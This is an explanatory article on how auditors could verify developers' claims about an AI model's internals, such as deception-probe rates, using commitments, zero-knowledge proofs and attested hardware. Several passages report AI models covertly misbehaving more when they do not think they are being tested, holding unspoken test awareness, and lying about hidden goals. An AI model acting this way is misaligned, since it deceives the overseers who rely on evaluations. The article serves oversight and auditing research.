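# Verifying claims about an AI model's internals without seeing its weights

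## Why can't an auditor simply check what a company says about its model?

The companies that build the most capable AI models keep them secret but publish measurements of them. Many of these measurements are test scores, but some describe what happens inside the model while it runs. Outsiders can't repeat those because they have no access to the model's internals. Researchers in cryptography and AI governance are looking for ways to check such measurements while keeping the model secret. Their two main tools are zero-knowledge proofs and attested hardware.

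Suppose a company tells an outside auditor that it ran a "deception probe" over a set of test conversations, and that the probe fired on 1% of them. The auditor can chat with the model through an account with the company, but does not have the model itself or the internal numbers that the probe read. The auditor therefore can't confirm or refute the 1% figure by chatting with the model.

### What the company is reporting

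A language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed while people use the model. When someone sends a message, the computer combines the text with the weights, layer after layer, and produces many new intermediate numbers, called activations, for each word of the reply.

No one reads activations one by one, so companies report summaries of them, called activation statistics. Anthropic gives an example in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is the long report a developer publishes with a new model). Anthropic's staff used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to find patterns in the activations and label them, for example as "strategic manipulation". They then sampled transcripts from training and recorded each pattern's highest level in each transcript. If that level was in the 99th percentile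 relative to a calibration set, they flagged the transcript for closer review.

A probe is a small classifier that someone trains to read activations and output a score for some property. The probes in Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, for example, score whether a model has just said something it believes to be false. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a number of its own and adds up the results. Say the probe reads only three activations, and in one conversation they are 2, −1 and 0.5. The probe's own weights, which have nothing to do with the model's, are 1, 1 and 2. The score is

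(2 × 1) + (−1 × 1) + (0.5 × 2) = 2.

If the threshold is 1.5, the probe fires. Real probes do the same with far more activations, and most then convert the score to a range from 0 to 1 (a score of 2 becomes about 0.88). This doesn't change which conversations score above the threshold, as long as the threshold is converted the same way. If the company runs the probe on 1,000 conversations and ten score above the threshold, it gets its 1% figure. An evaluation run is one execution of a fixed test on a fixed model, with its recorded result.

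Small changes to the threshold or the model can change the percentage. The conversation above would have passed with a threshold of 2.5. It would also have passed if a slightly different version of the model had produced a first activation of 1 instead of 2, because the score would then be 1. The auditor sees only the percentage, not the threshold, the model version or the activations.

### Why auditors want to look inside

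An auditor could ignore the internals and judge the model by its behaviour, which is how most audits have worked. The demand for more access goes back largely to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), which sorts the possible kinds of access and argues that the most common kind is too weak. The table applies the paper's categories to the 1% claim.

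| Access | What the auditor gets | Can the auditor work out the 1%? |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | No |
| Grey-box | Some internal signals, such as word probabilities or certain activations | Only if the signals include the activations that the probe reads |
| De facto white-box | Permission to run any process on the model indirectly, without copying the weights | Yes, but on a system that the company controls |
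| White-box | Weights, activations and the ability to retrain the model | Yes |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, training data, the company's internal findings | No, though the auditor can read how the company got it |

Casper and colleagues argue against black-box audits first because a model has far too many possible inputs for anyone to test them all. Auditors have to guess which inputs matter, and they miss failures that ordinary test sets do not trigger. The researchers also point out that a developer who knows the test can adjust the model's answers on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

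Practice has changed slowly since then. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) still describes black-box access as typical of third-party evaluations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that evaluators tend to get days with a model rather than weeks. The EU's code of practice asks for "appropriate" access without defining it.

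The argument for looking inside models has become stronger because they now often recognise tests. Apollo Research, which tests developers' models for deception before release, describes the problem in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026). In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's model o3. When it removed passages in which o3 speculated about being in a test, the model's rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When it inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The model behaved worse when it was not thinking about tests, so a test that it recognised would have made it look better than it was. An auditor with only a chat window could not have run this experiment, because it requires rewriting the model's reasoning partway through.

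o3's suspicions that it was being tested appeared in its written reasoning, but a model can also represent that it is in a test without mentioning it. Apollo cites Anthropic's work on Mythos Preview, where the written reasoning showed awareness of the test at a rate of 0.8%, while probes and a related tool that turns activations into text found unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5%. Apollo concludes that evaluators should get intermediate activations by default wherever they can reasonably suspect this kind of behaviour. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it would be one of the evaluators, but the gap between the two rates is large and comes from a developer with little reason to exaggerate it. Outsiders still have to take such figures on trust.

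An experiment by Hollinsworth and colleagues shows more directly why text can fail to settle a question. They took two models trained to have different hidden goals and had both deny having one particular goal. The denial was true for one model and a lie for the other. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, so a reader couldn't tell the lies from the honest denials. A probe on the models' activations caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials, though probes do much worse in some other settings.

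### Both sides have something to hide

A company could solve this problem by giving the auditor its model's weights, but companies refuse because anyone with a copy of the weights has the product. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) puts the cost of training a leading model in the tens of millions of dollars. A thief could also remove the model's safeguards. Activations are sensitive too, to the extent that someone could use them to reconstruct parts of the model. According to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), no outside evaluator is known to have received an unencrypted copy of a leading model's weights so that a test could stay secret.

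The auditor also has secrets to protect, chiefly the test questions. If these get into a model's training data, later scores measure memory. This can happen even when everyone acts in good faith. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of such leakage in roughly half of the 31 models it examined. Some questions, such as those about weapons, are also dangerous in themselves.

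Bucknall and colleagues call this the mutual privacy problem and define it with sets. Each side has information it wants to keep private and information it needs from the other. There is a privacy problem if what the evaluator needs overlaps with what the owner wants to hide, or if what the owner needs overlaps with what the evaluator wants to hide. If both overlaps exist, the problem is mutual. Activations belong in the first overlap. Test questions belong in the second, though less directly. The owner doesn't strictly need to read them, but it wants assurance that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits, and the simplest way to get that is to watch what the evaluator types.

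An auditor may want to hide a test's method as well as its questions. Volkswagen knew the official emissions test procedure in detail, so it could fit some of its cars with software that inferred from the steering wheel's position, the speed and other signals whether a test was under way, and changed the car's emissions accordingly. An AI developer would not need such software, since it usually knows when a test is taking place and it runs the system being tested.

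For now, evaluators rely on contracts to keep their test questions private. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs well-known reasoning tests, has a testing policy, *ARC Prize Verified*, that requires developers to agree not to retain any data from its questions. The foundation still calls the question set it uses on commercial models "semi-private", because the questions pass through the developers' systems and some may leak over time. In mid-2026, Anthropic began requiring users of its new model, Claude Fable 5, to let it keep their prompts for 30 days. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reported that the foundation declined to run its verified tests on the model.

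Some arrangements fall between taking the company's word and handing over the weights. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, prefer audits on the company's own premises but consider them not yet feasible. Casper and colleagues suggest that the company keep the weights on its servers and let auditors run their analyses there through an interface, which is the "de facto white-box" row of the table. This protects the weights well enough but does much less for the auditor, because the company's machines still handle the requests and return the results. An auditor who asks for the activations in a given conversation receives a list of numbers and has to trust that they came from the right model.

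### Three questions about any reported number

The 1% claim can fail in three ways, and different evidence bears on each. The company may have used the wrong model, it may not have run the computation it describes, or the result may not mean what the company says.

A company can report results from the wrong model without committing fraud. Developers save many versions of a model during training, and the one they study is often not the one they sell. Most results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 come from the final versions, but all the activations in its section on model internals come from an early one. Anthropic discloses this, as it did for Mythos Preview, but an outsider could not have discovered it otherwise.

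Substitution can also happen while a test is running. When outside groups tested Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's filters stopped some of their questions before they reached the model. In Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered these questions instead, and the coding app recorded the switch only in a separate log. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Opus had replaced Fable on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index. On one set of graduate-level science questions, another firm, Vals AI, measured a score of 93% when it included the substitute's answers and 56% when it counted each refusal as a failure. A company could also swap models deliberately. Bucknall and colleagues see a plain commercial motive for this, since the version that does best in an audit may not be the one that customers like best. Any remedy has to start by establishing which model the company's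 claims are about. One way to do this is with a commitment, a short published value that fixes the contents of a secret file so that its owner cannot later replace it unnoticed.

Even if the company used the right model, it may not have done what it says it did. It may have used a different threshold, left out some conversations, or run code with a bug in it. Trask and colleagues use "veracity" for a closely related worry about rented computers, that the operator could run one program, claim to have run another, and send back false results. In the toy example, someone has to establish that the three activations came from this model reading this conversation, that the probe's weights were 1, 1 and 2, and that the sum was compared with a threshold of 1.5.

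The result can pass on both counts and still mislead. In one of their tests, Hollinsworth and colleagues use a threshold at which the probe wrongly fires on 1% of honest material. At a threshold like that, a probe would fire on about 1% of conversations in which the model never lied. A probe that could not tell lies from honest statements would also fire on about 1%, however often the model lied. The company's figure could therefore come from a very honest model or a very bad probe. Selective reporting can also mislead. Trask and colleagues point to a developer that tried 27 private versions of its model on a public leaderboard and published the best score, which may have been genuine.

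Cryptography and hardware can do little about what a number means. They are aimed at the model's identity and at the computation.

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that a statement about secret data is true, and it reveals nothing else about the data. The company, as the prover, would produce a file to accompany its claim. The auditor, as the verifier, would check the file on an ordinary computer and learn that a model with this particular commitment gives this probe result on these conversations, without learning the model's weights. The main obstacle is the amount of computation required, and Charnock and colleagues expect that such tools must become more efficient on large computations before anyone can rely on them at scale. The proposals for such audits that Bucknall and colleagues reviewed in early 2025 also addressed only half of the secrecy problem, because they hid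 the model from the auditor but assumed that the owner could see the whole audit.

Another approach is to use attested hardware, which the industry calls confidential computing. The company's weights and the auditor's questions both go into an enclave, an isolated and encrypted area of a computer that even the machine's operator is not meant to read or alter. The chip signs a report, called an attestation, that identifies the software running in the enclave, and both parties check it before they send anything in. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes an early trial by Anthropic, the UK's AI safety institute and the nonprofit OpenMined. They used GPT-2, an old model whose weights anyone can download, and a public set of biology questions, so neither side had real secrets to protect. In November 2026 Trask and colleagues reported the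 first such test with real secrets on both sides, which used unpublished safety prompts to test Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The evaluators scored the model's answers but did not examine its activations.

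## How can a reported result be tied to one undisclosed model?

An auditor who can't see a model can still hold its owner to one version of it if, before the test, the owner publishes a commitment, which is a short value computed from the weight file. The commitment ties the result to that file, so the owner can't test another model and pass it off as the first. Verifying that customers use the same model is a separate, harder problem.

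### Fixing a file without showing it

The simplest commitment is a hash. A hash function turns a file of any size into a value of fixed length, which is 32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256. Changing any part of the file, even a single weight from 0.031 to 0.032, changes about half of the bits in the hash. Different files with the same hash must exist, because there are more possible files than 32-byte values, but finding two by trial and error would take around 2¹²⁸ attempts.

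A good commitment has two properties. It is binding if the owner can't produce a second file that fits the published value, and hiding if the value reveals nothing about the file. A bare hash is binding but not completely hiding, because anyone who guesses the file can hash the guess and compare. Nobody will guess billions of weights. Still, a bare hash would expose a company whose secret model was an exact copy of one that anyone can download. The usual remedy, which Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, give as their example of a commitment, is to append a random number r to the file m before hashing:

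c = Hash(m ‖ r)

The owner keeps r secret, and without it nobody can confirm a guess.

With a single hash, checking any part of the model means hashing all of it. A Merkle root avoids this. For a model with four layers, the owner hashes each layer, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes the two values that remain:

root = H( H( H(L₁) ‖ H(L₂) ) ‖ H( H(L₃) ‖ H(L₄) ) )

To show that L₃ belongs to the model, the owner supplies L₃, the hash of L₄ and the combined hash of L₁ and L₂, and the auditor recomputes the root from these. For a model with 32 layers, the owner supplies only five hashes along with the layer. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) uses such a root as the model's public identity and does the check inside a zero-knowledge proof, so the auditor never receives a layer.

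Computing hashes inside a zero-knowledge proof takes a lot of computation, so some systems treat the weights as a polynomial instead. For a model with only two weights, 3 and 5, the polynomial is the straight line that equals 3 at x = 0 and 5 at x = 1. That line is 3 + 2x, which equals 23 at x = 10. If someone changes the second weight to 6, the line becomes 3 + 3x, which equals 33 at x = 10. The two lines agree only at x = 0, so a check at one random point almost certainly exposes the change. A billion weights give a polynomial in 30 variables, and the arithmetic wraps around at a prime number near 2²⁵⁵, but the principle is the same.

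In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the owner publishes a commitment to this polynomial and can later prove the polynomial's value at any point without revealing the weights. Here too, hiding the weights requires random numbers. Without them, an auditor who guessed one row's weights could confirm the guess by recomputing that row's commitment, because the system rounds the weights coarsely. The system therefore mixes a fresh random number into each row. The owner commits once per version of the model, which takes a little over two minutes per billion weights on one graphics processor.

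### Committing before the test

A commitment is much less useful if the company makes it after seeing the test. Suppose the auditor sends the company the 1,000 test conversations first. The company could train its model a little further, until the deception probe rarely flagged those conversations, and then commit to the new weights. It could truthfully prove that the committed model gives a rate of 1%, and every check would pass. Requiring the company to commit first prevents this, because further training would change the weights so that they no longer matched the published value.

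In Liang and colleagues' protocol, the auditor fixes what to measure, the company commits to the weights, and the auditor chooses the test inputs only after that. For a probe, the first step would also have to fix the probe's weights and threshold, or the company could move the threshold after seeing the scores. Wang's system lets an auditor save time by checking the proofs for only some of a model's layers. The auditor must pick those layers after the company has committed to the results of all of them, because a company that knew the selection in advance could tamper with the other layers.

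Committing to a model before the test does little if the test is public, since the company may already have trained on the questions. A secret test also loses some of its value once used. In Liang and colleagues' protocol, the company sees the test inputs as soon as the auditor sends them, so the auditor would want new ones for the next version. Unless the company has to say beforehand which commitment counts, it could also commit to many versions and report only the best, like the developer that picked its best leaderboard score.

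### The model that customers get

The published value doesn't show which model the company serves to its customers. A company could commit to a cautious model, pass the audit and serve customers a different one. This is a form of model substitution, which *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes as a provider covertly using a different model from the one it advertises. Providers usually do this to save money, though they may also reroute requests when they are busy.

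Most of the evidence concerns firms that run or resell other companies' models. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 academic papers. They examined three closely, testing 24 endpoints, each of which is one model as offered by one provider. Their fingerprinting tool sends an endpoint a set of questions and compares the answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed this test. At two of the resellers, the model sold as OpenAI's GPT-5 answered more like GLM-4, a small model that anyone can download. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% on medical exam questions through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers.

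Zhang and colleagues also tested the tool on endpoints they had set up themselves. It was right 96% of the time and wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases. Errors this rare can't account for eleven failures, but a fingerprint match is still only evidence about which model was running.

A provider can make a substitution harder to detect by using a model similar to the advertised one, or by substituting it for only some requests. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish a model's text from that of a quantised copy, which stores its weights at lower precision to save memory. The classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. A statistical comparison of outputs did better on larger models, but it stopped working when the provider sent only a fifth of requests to the quantised copy.

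Newer methods do better. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, measures how surprising each reply would be if the advertised model had written it. It then corrects for settings that honest providers also change and counts the replies that are still surprising. In simulations where a provider used a substitute model for 10% of requests, the method needed 200 requests to catch the provider at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test cases, and it flagged honest services at most 7% of the time. In the other three cases, the substitute was the advertised model's previous release, and in one of those the method never caught it.

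In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use simpler questions, such as asking a model to pick from a list of numbers or colours. Different models tend to pick different ones. An audit takes 250 requests, costs less than five cents on the models they priced, and works on both open and closed models.

All of these tests compare the suspect service with a trusted reference. *API-TAIL* requires the advertised model's weights, and Miao and colleagues compare a reseller with an official service that they assume is honest. If the developer itself is under suspicion, its official service is no longer a safe reference, and its weights are secret. Miao and colleagues also note that their test checks behaviour and can't tell a different model from a hidden prompt or an added tool. The research therefore gives good reason to distrust unofficial resellers, but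 very little evidence about whether a leading developer sells the same model that it had audited.

A commitment could supply the missing reference if the company also had to prove that the committed model wrote its replies. Guo and colleagues propose doing this for a small sample. The auditor sends requests that look like anyone else's, receives the replies, and only then asks for proofs. Suppose the company cheats on a tenth of all requests, and the check exposes only 1% of the bad replies. Each request then has a 0.1% chance of exposing the company, and over 3,000 requests the chance of catching it is

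1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.01)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

The number of requests doesn't depend on the size of the service, so the audit adds little work for a company that answers billions of them. But the calculation assumes that the company can't recognise the auditor, and Volkswagen's software shows how badly a test can fail when that assumption is wrong. Guo and colleagues also consider a provider that cheats to cut its costs or inflate its bills. A developer that passed the audit with one version and sold another because customers preferred it would have a different motive, and might not save any money. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes attaching a hardware-signed statement to replies, so that users could check that they were talking to the audited model.

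### Quantised copies

Even an honest company may have several files that it considers one model. It may train at high precision and serve a quantised copy. The hashes of the original and the copy have nothing in common, so comparing the published values can't show whether the files are closely related. A proof can add another file. Liang and colleagues, for example, convert the weights to integers and run their proofs on that copy. The auditor may therefore get a valid result about a file that no customer uses.

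The effect of using an 8-bit copy in place of the original model varies. In Cai and colleagues' tests, the larger of two Llama 3 models scored 78.2% on a broad knowledge test and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%. On a mathematics test, the smaller model scored 20.4% and its copy 15.2%. These scores don't show how much a probe's results would change. If the probe counts conversations that score above 1.5, a conversation that scores 1.51 on the original and 1.49 on the copy is no longer counted. The reported percentage will hardly change if few conversations score that close to the threshold, but the auditor can't tell from the percentage alone how many do.

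Guo and colleagues measure the difference between the full-precision model a company commits to and the working copy it serves. While serving a request, the company records the scores the working copy gives to possible next words, and it later proves how far these were from the committed model's scores. Ordinary rounding produces small, predictable distances. A cheaper model produces much larger ones, and coarser rounding spreads them out. This ties the working copy's outputs to the committed model, but it doesn't directly show that the activations, which a probe reads, stayed close.

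### Updates

A commitment to a model's weights remains valid after the company has replaced them. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, point out that regulators assess a model at the start and then assume that the service will keep using it. To test that assumption, they monitored 189 endpoints at ten providers for more than four months. Every hour they sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model gave to the most likely first words of its reply. They found 37 suspected changes at seven of the providers, and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Nebius, a cloud company, told them that it makes changes regularly but wouldn't give details.

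This method compares a service's current outputs with its earlier ones, so it needs no reference model and could be used on a developer that keeps its weights secret. In laboratory tests it was sensitive enough to detect a single step of further training, and hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year per endpoint. But the service has to return the probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable endpoints on the marketplace OpenRouter did. An alarm could also mean either that the company changed the model or that it just moved the model to different hardware.

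A deployed AI system can change without any change to its model's weights. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran on X with altered standing instructions. A commitment to Grok's weights would have matched throughout. A commitment to Claude Fable 5's weights would also have matched while Anthropic's filters were sending some of that model's questions to a weaker one.

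### What has to be public

The software that loads a weight file determines how its numbers are used in the computation, so the same file run with different software is a different model. A commitment to the weights is therefore of little use unless the auditor also knows which software runs them. The hash also depends on the order in which the file stores the numbers, so Wang fixes a standard order before hashing.

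The public part of Liang and colleagues' protocol includes the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers and operations), the quantity to measure, the test inputs and the rules for rounding the weights. Disclosing the architecture reveals nothing new in their case, because they work with model families whose designs are already public. For tests in secure hardware, Cai and colleagues say the software running the model needs to be open source and users need some way to get or verify the right model hashes. *Attestable Audits* calls for published hashes of the model, the audit code and the underlying software, with build steps that others can verify.

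The hardware must also measure the model file, and Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, notes that not all deployments do this. Without that measurement, an operator could swap the model and still have a valid signed record of what the AI system did, because the signature only shows who held the key.

Leading developers may refuse to publish this much. Guo and colleagues treat the architecture as confidential along with the weights. Cai and colleagues report that several providers have closed off smaller leaks too, removing or restricting a public interface feature after researchers showed that they could use it to reconstruct a model's full output scores.

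A company could publish a hash of its software and architecture instead of the originals. It couldn't then change them unnoticed, but the auditor still wouldn't know what they do. Software that no outsider has read could load the committed weights and then pass the difficult questions to another model. Someone the auditor trusts would have to read the code, even if the public never does.

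## How does a zero-knowledge proof show that a hidden model produced a result?

A commitment fixes which weights a company is talking about, but it doesn't connect any result to them. The company also has to prove that running those weights on particular inputs gives the number it reports. An auditor who had the weights could check this by running the model again. A zero-knowledge proof lets an auditor without them make a series of small random checks on the company's calculation instead. If the company had altered the calculation anywhere, it would almost certainly fail one of the checks.

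Liang and colleagues write the company's claim as

v = L(f(S))

Here S is the set of test inputs, f is the model, L is a formula that turns the model's outputs into one number, and v is the number the company reports. L might measure how badly the model predicts the next word of a text.

| Part of the claim | What the auditor sees |
|---|---|
| Test inputs S | All of them |
| Architecture of the model f | All of it |
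| Weights of the model f | A commitment |
| Activations computed on the way from S to the output | Commitments |
| Formula L | All of it |
| Result v | The number itself |

### Turning the model into whole numbers

Computers normally run language models on decimals, which they round slightly at every step. The proofs need exact arithmetic, so the company first multiplies every number by a fixed scale and rounds it to a whole number. With a scale of 1,000, a weight of 0.0312 becomes 31.

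The calculation then takes place in a finite field, where results wrap around at a fixed prime number, much as hours wrap around at 12. If the prime is 10,007, then −31 becomes 9,976, because adding 31 to 9,976 gives 10,007, which counts as 0. Liang and colleagues use a prime near 2²⁵⁵, which is easily large enough for the model's numbers and, more importantly, leaves a cheater almost no chance of succeeding by luck.

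### Checking a multiplication without redoing it

Most of a language model's computation is multiplying large grids of activations by large grids of weights. Each number in the result is a dot product, which the computer calculates by multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Liang and colleagues check these dot products with sumcheck, a protocol from the early 1990s that reduces a claim about a long sum to a claim about a single point.

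Suppose a company has committed to four activations (2, 1, 3, 2) and four weights (1, 4, 2, 1). It claims that their dot product is

(2 × 1) + (1 × 4) + (3 × 2) + (2 × 1) = 14.

The company cuts each list in half and draws a line through each pair of matching entries. The first and third activations, 2 and 3, lie on the line 2 + x, which equals 2 at x = 0 and 3 at x = 1. The second and fourth lie on 1 + x. The weights lie on 1 + x and 4 − 3x. The company multiplies each activation line by its weight line, adds up the products and sends the auditor the answer:

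(2 + x)(1 + x) + (1 + x)(4 − 3x) = 6 + 4x − 2x²

This formula equals 6 at x = 0, the contribution from the first halves of the lists, and 8 at x = 1, the contribution from the second halves. The auditor checks that 6 + 8 = 14 and then picks a random value for x, say 2. Putting 2 into the lines shrinks the activations to (4, 3) and the weights to (3, −2). The formula gives 6 + 8 − 8 = 6, so the company now has to show that the dot product of these shorter lists is also 6, which is true because 4 × 3 + 3 × (−2) = 6.

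A second round works the same way. If the auditor picks 3 this time, the activations reduce to the number 1 and the weights to −12. The company then has to show that their product is −12. These two numbers are values of the polynomials that the company committed to at the start, so the auditor can check them against the commitments.

Suppose the company claims 16 instead of 14. Its first formula must give two values that add up to 16, so it can't send the true one. It might send 7 + 4x − 2x², which passes the first check because 7 + 9 = 16. But at x = 2 this formula gives 7, while the dot product of the shorter lists is 6. The company now has to support a false claim about the shorter lists, and then one about two single numbers, which the auditor can detect using the commitments. The false claim goes undetected only if the company's false formula happens to agree with the true one at the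 auditor's random x. Two different formulas of this kind agree at two points at most, and the auditor chooses x from about 2²⁵⁵ values.

A sumcheck on a list of 4,096 entries needs only 12 rounds, with a few numbers in each. Random numbers combine all the rows of one grid, and all the columns of the other, into a single dot product, so the auditor needs one sumcheck for the whole multiplication instead of one for every number in a grid.

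The two sides don't need to be in contact during these rounds. The company can get each "random" number by hashing the messages it has produced so far, so it has no practical way to steer the choice. The whole exchange then becomes one file that anyone can check later. Wang's system uses the SHA-256 hash function for this.

### Functions that need a table

Between the multiplications, a model applies functions that sums and products can't express exactly. One is softmax, which uses exponentials to turn a list of scores into positive shares that add up to 1. For these functions, both sides use a public table that lists each allowed input with its correct output. The company proves that each input-output pair it used is in the table, without revealing which pair.

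Take a function that turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves others alone. A table for the inputs −1, 0, 1 and 2 has the outputs 0, 0, 1 and 2. The auditor picks a random number, say 10, and merges each pair into one value, the input plus 10 times the output. The table becomes −1, 0, 11 and 22. If the company applied the function to 1, 2 and 1 again, its own merged values are 11, 22 and 11. It then shows that the following holds for a random β:

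1/(β + 11) + 1/(β + 22) + 1/(β + 11) = 2/(β + 11) + 1/(β + 22)

The left side has one term for each time the company used the function. The right side has one term for each table entry, multiplied by the number of times the company used it, so unused entries drop out. If the company had pretended that the function turns 1 into 2, its merged value would have been 21. The left side would then contain 1/(β + 21), and the two sides could be equal at only a few values of β. Both sides are sums, so sumcheck can be used to check them.

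The auditor builds the table, because a company that built it could substitute a different function. A single table for exponentials would be very large, so Liang and colleagues split the input into digits and use a small table for each digit. For example, e⁻³⁷ equals e⁻³⁰ × e⁻⁷, so two tables of ten entries can replace one table of a hundred.

### Linking the layers and hiding the numbers

Liang and colleagues' proof starts from the reported result and works backwards through the model, turning each claim about a layer's output into one claim about that layer's weights and another about its input. Each layer's input is the previous layer's output, so the auditor checks that the claims about them match exactly. Without this check, the company could correctly prove each layer using unrelated activations. The final input claim is about the test inputs, which the auditor already has.

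The steps so far would leak information. In the example, the auditor learned the numbers 1 and −12, which are combinations of secret activations and secret weights. Liang and colleagues therefore add random numbers to every message without breaking the checks. The company also proves that its final values match the commitments without revealing the rows of numbers behind them.

Cryptographers test whether a proof leaks anything by asking if someone without the secret could have faked the whole exchange. In the method Wang describes, the faker replaces the commitments to each layer's activations with random values. This works because each real commitment includes a fresh random number that makes it look random too. The faker can also set the challenges in advance, which a real company can't do. If nobody can tell the fake from a real proof, the real proof can't reveal anything about the weights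 beyond the claim being proved.

### From small models to language models

In 2024, two papers applied such proofs to audits. In one, *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues proved test results for models with secret weights. They made one proof for each test item, attached a hash of the weights, and bundled the proofs together. The simplest bundle reveals every answer to the auditor, and a competitor could use those answers to train a copy of the model. The paper also describes a proof that would combine the answers and release only the final score. The largest model tested had about a million weights, and the language model had 250,000, roughly 500 times fewer than the smallest GPT-2.

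*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) applies zero-knowledge proofs to training as well. In its system, ZkAudit, a company commits to its data and weights and proves that training on that data produced those weights. An auditor can then ask for the value of any function of the data and weights, and the company returns the value with a proof that it is correct. For a recommender system, the function might check whether the company ranks an item lower than its own model would.

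Proving training required more careful arithmetic than earlier systems used. A finite field has no rounding operation, so the company proves a rounded division using multiplication. For example, to prove that 17 ÷ 5 rounds to 3, it shows that 2 × 17 + 5 = 10 × 3 + 9 and that the remainder, 9, is less than 10. On a standard image test, rounding to the nearest integer instead of always rounding down raised accuracy by around 10 percentage points. The researchers tested ZkAudit only on image classifiers and simple recommender systems, and left language models to future work.

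### An auditor's choice of test

Liang and colleagues' protocol, published in October 2026, brings this kind of audit to language models, but leaves out the proof of training. An audit has five steps:

1. The auditor chooses the formula L and the range of results that would count as a pass. The company turns L and the model's architecture into a fixed set of equations.
2. The company commits to the weights, and only then receives the test inputs.
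3. The company runs the model, then commits to the result and to the activations at every layer.
4. The company proves the layers one by one, from last to first, and the auditor checks that the claims link up.
5. The auditor checks the remaining claims against the commitments, the test inputs and the public tables. It accepts if everything matches and the result falls in the agreed range.

The default formula is the loss, which measures how surprised the model is by a text. Suppose a text has two words to predict, and the model gives the correct word a probability of 0.5 the first time and 0.25 the second. The loss is

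−ln 0.5 − ln 0.25 ≈ 0.69 + 1.39 = 2.08.

A model that predicted both words with certainty would have a loss of 0. The auditor can also use the loss for other tests. The difference in loss between texts about two groups of people gives a fairness gap. An unusually low loss on one document suggests that the model memorised it during training. To test safety, the auditor can measure the loss on a set of refusals or toxic texts, or apply a public scoring formula to the model's outputs. Only the last part of the proof differs between tests, and it takes at most 1.5% of the proving time.

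A low loss on refusals means that the model assigns a high probability to the auditor's refusals, which is related to, but not the same as, how often it would refuse when writing freely. The auditor also needs to know what counts as a good result. Liang and colleagues cite earlier work in which further training on biomedical text cut the loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99. That drop is much larger than the rounding in their system, but they say that each new task would still need its own calibration to set the passing range.

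The protocol assumes that the company may lie at any step but that the auditor is semi-honest. A semi-honest auditor may try to work out the weights from what it sees, but it follows the procedure and reports the outcome truthfully. The privacy guarantee therefore doesn't cover an auditor that breaks the rules to extract more information, and nothing in the protocol stops an auditor from falsely announcing that the company failed.

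For a model with 1.3 billion weights and a text of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), the proof contains 1,926 separate arguments. Liang and colleagues calculate that a false result would pass with a probability of about 2⁻¹²⁷, nearly all of which comes from the chance that someone breaks the underlying cryptography. However, they timed the main operations on made-up numbers, in grids the same size as those in real models, and don't report a proved loss for any real model's weights.

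### One proof per layer

Wang's system, NanoZK, makes a separate proof for each layer instead of working back through the whole model. The proofs don't depend on one another, so many computers can produce them at once, and an auditor can recheck one layer on its own. For matrix products, NanoZK writes an equation for each multiplication instead of using sumcheck. The attention step of one modest layer on a 128-token text takes about 8.4 million of these equations.

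Separate proofs need something to hold them together. The company commits to the activations at each boundary between layers. The proof for layer 7, for example, shows that the company knows activations matching the commitment at boundary 6, weights matching the model's published identity, and activations matching the commitment at boundary 7, and that the layer turns the first set of activations into the second. The proof for layer 8 has to start from the same commitment at boundary 7. The commitments then go into a chain of hashes:

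cₗ = H(cₗ₋₁ ‖ Bₗ ‖ ℓ)

Here Bₗ is the commitment to the activations after layer ℓ, cₗ₋₁ is the previous hash in the chain, and H is the hash function. If the company changed one commitment, every later hash would change. The auditor computes these hashes outside the proofs because computing each one inside would add about 25,000 equations.

Wang adds up the ways in which a company could cheat. A model with 32 layers has 34 parts, including the steps that read in the text and produce the final output. In each part, the company could try to forge the proof, open a commitment in two different ways, or find two inputs with the same hash. Wang takes the chance of success to be at most 2⁻¹²⁸ for each of these, which gives

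3 × 34 × 2⁻¹²⁸ ≈ 3 × 10⁻³⁷.

This bound holds only if the auditor checks every layer. It also assumes that nobody can solve the discrete logarithm problem, which a large quantum computer could. So far, Wang has measured proofs of complete layers only up to a width of 128, a sixth of the width of the smallest GPT-2.

### How close is the proved model to the real one?

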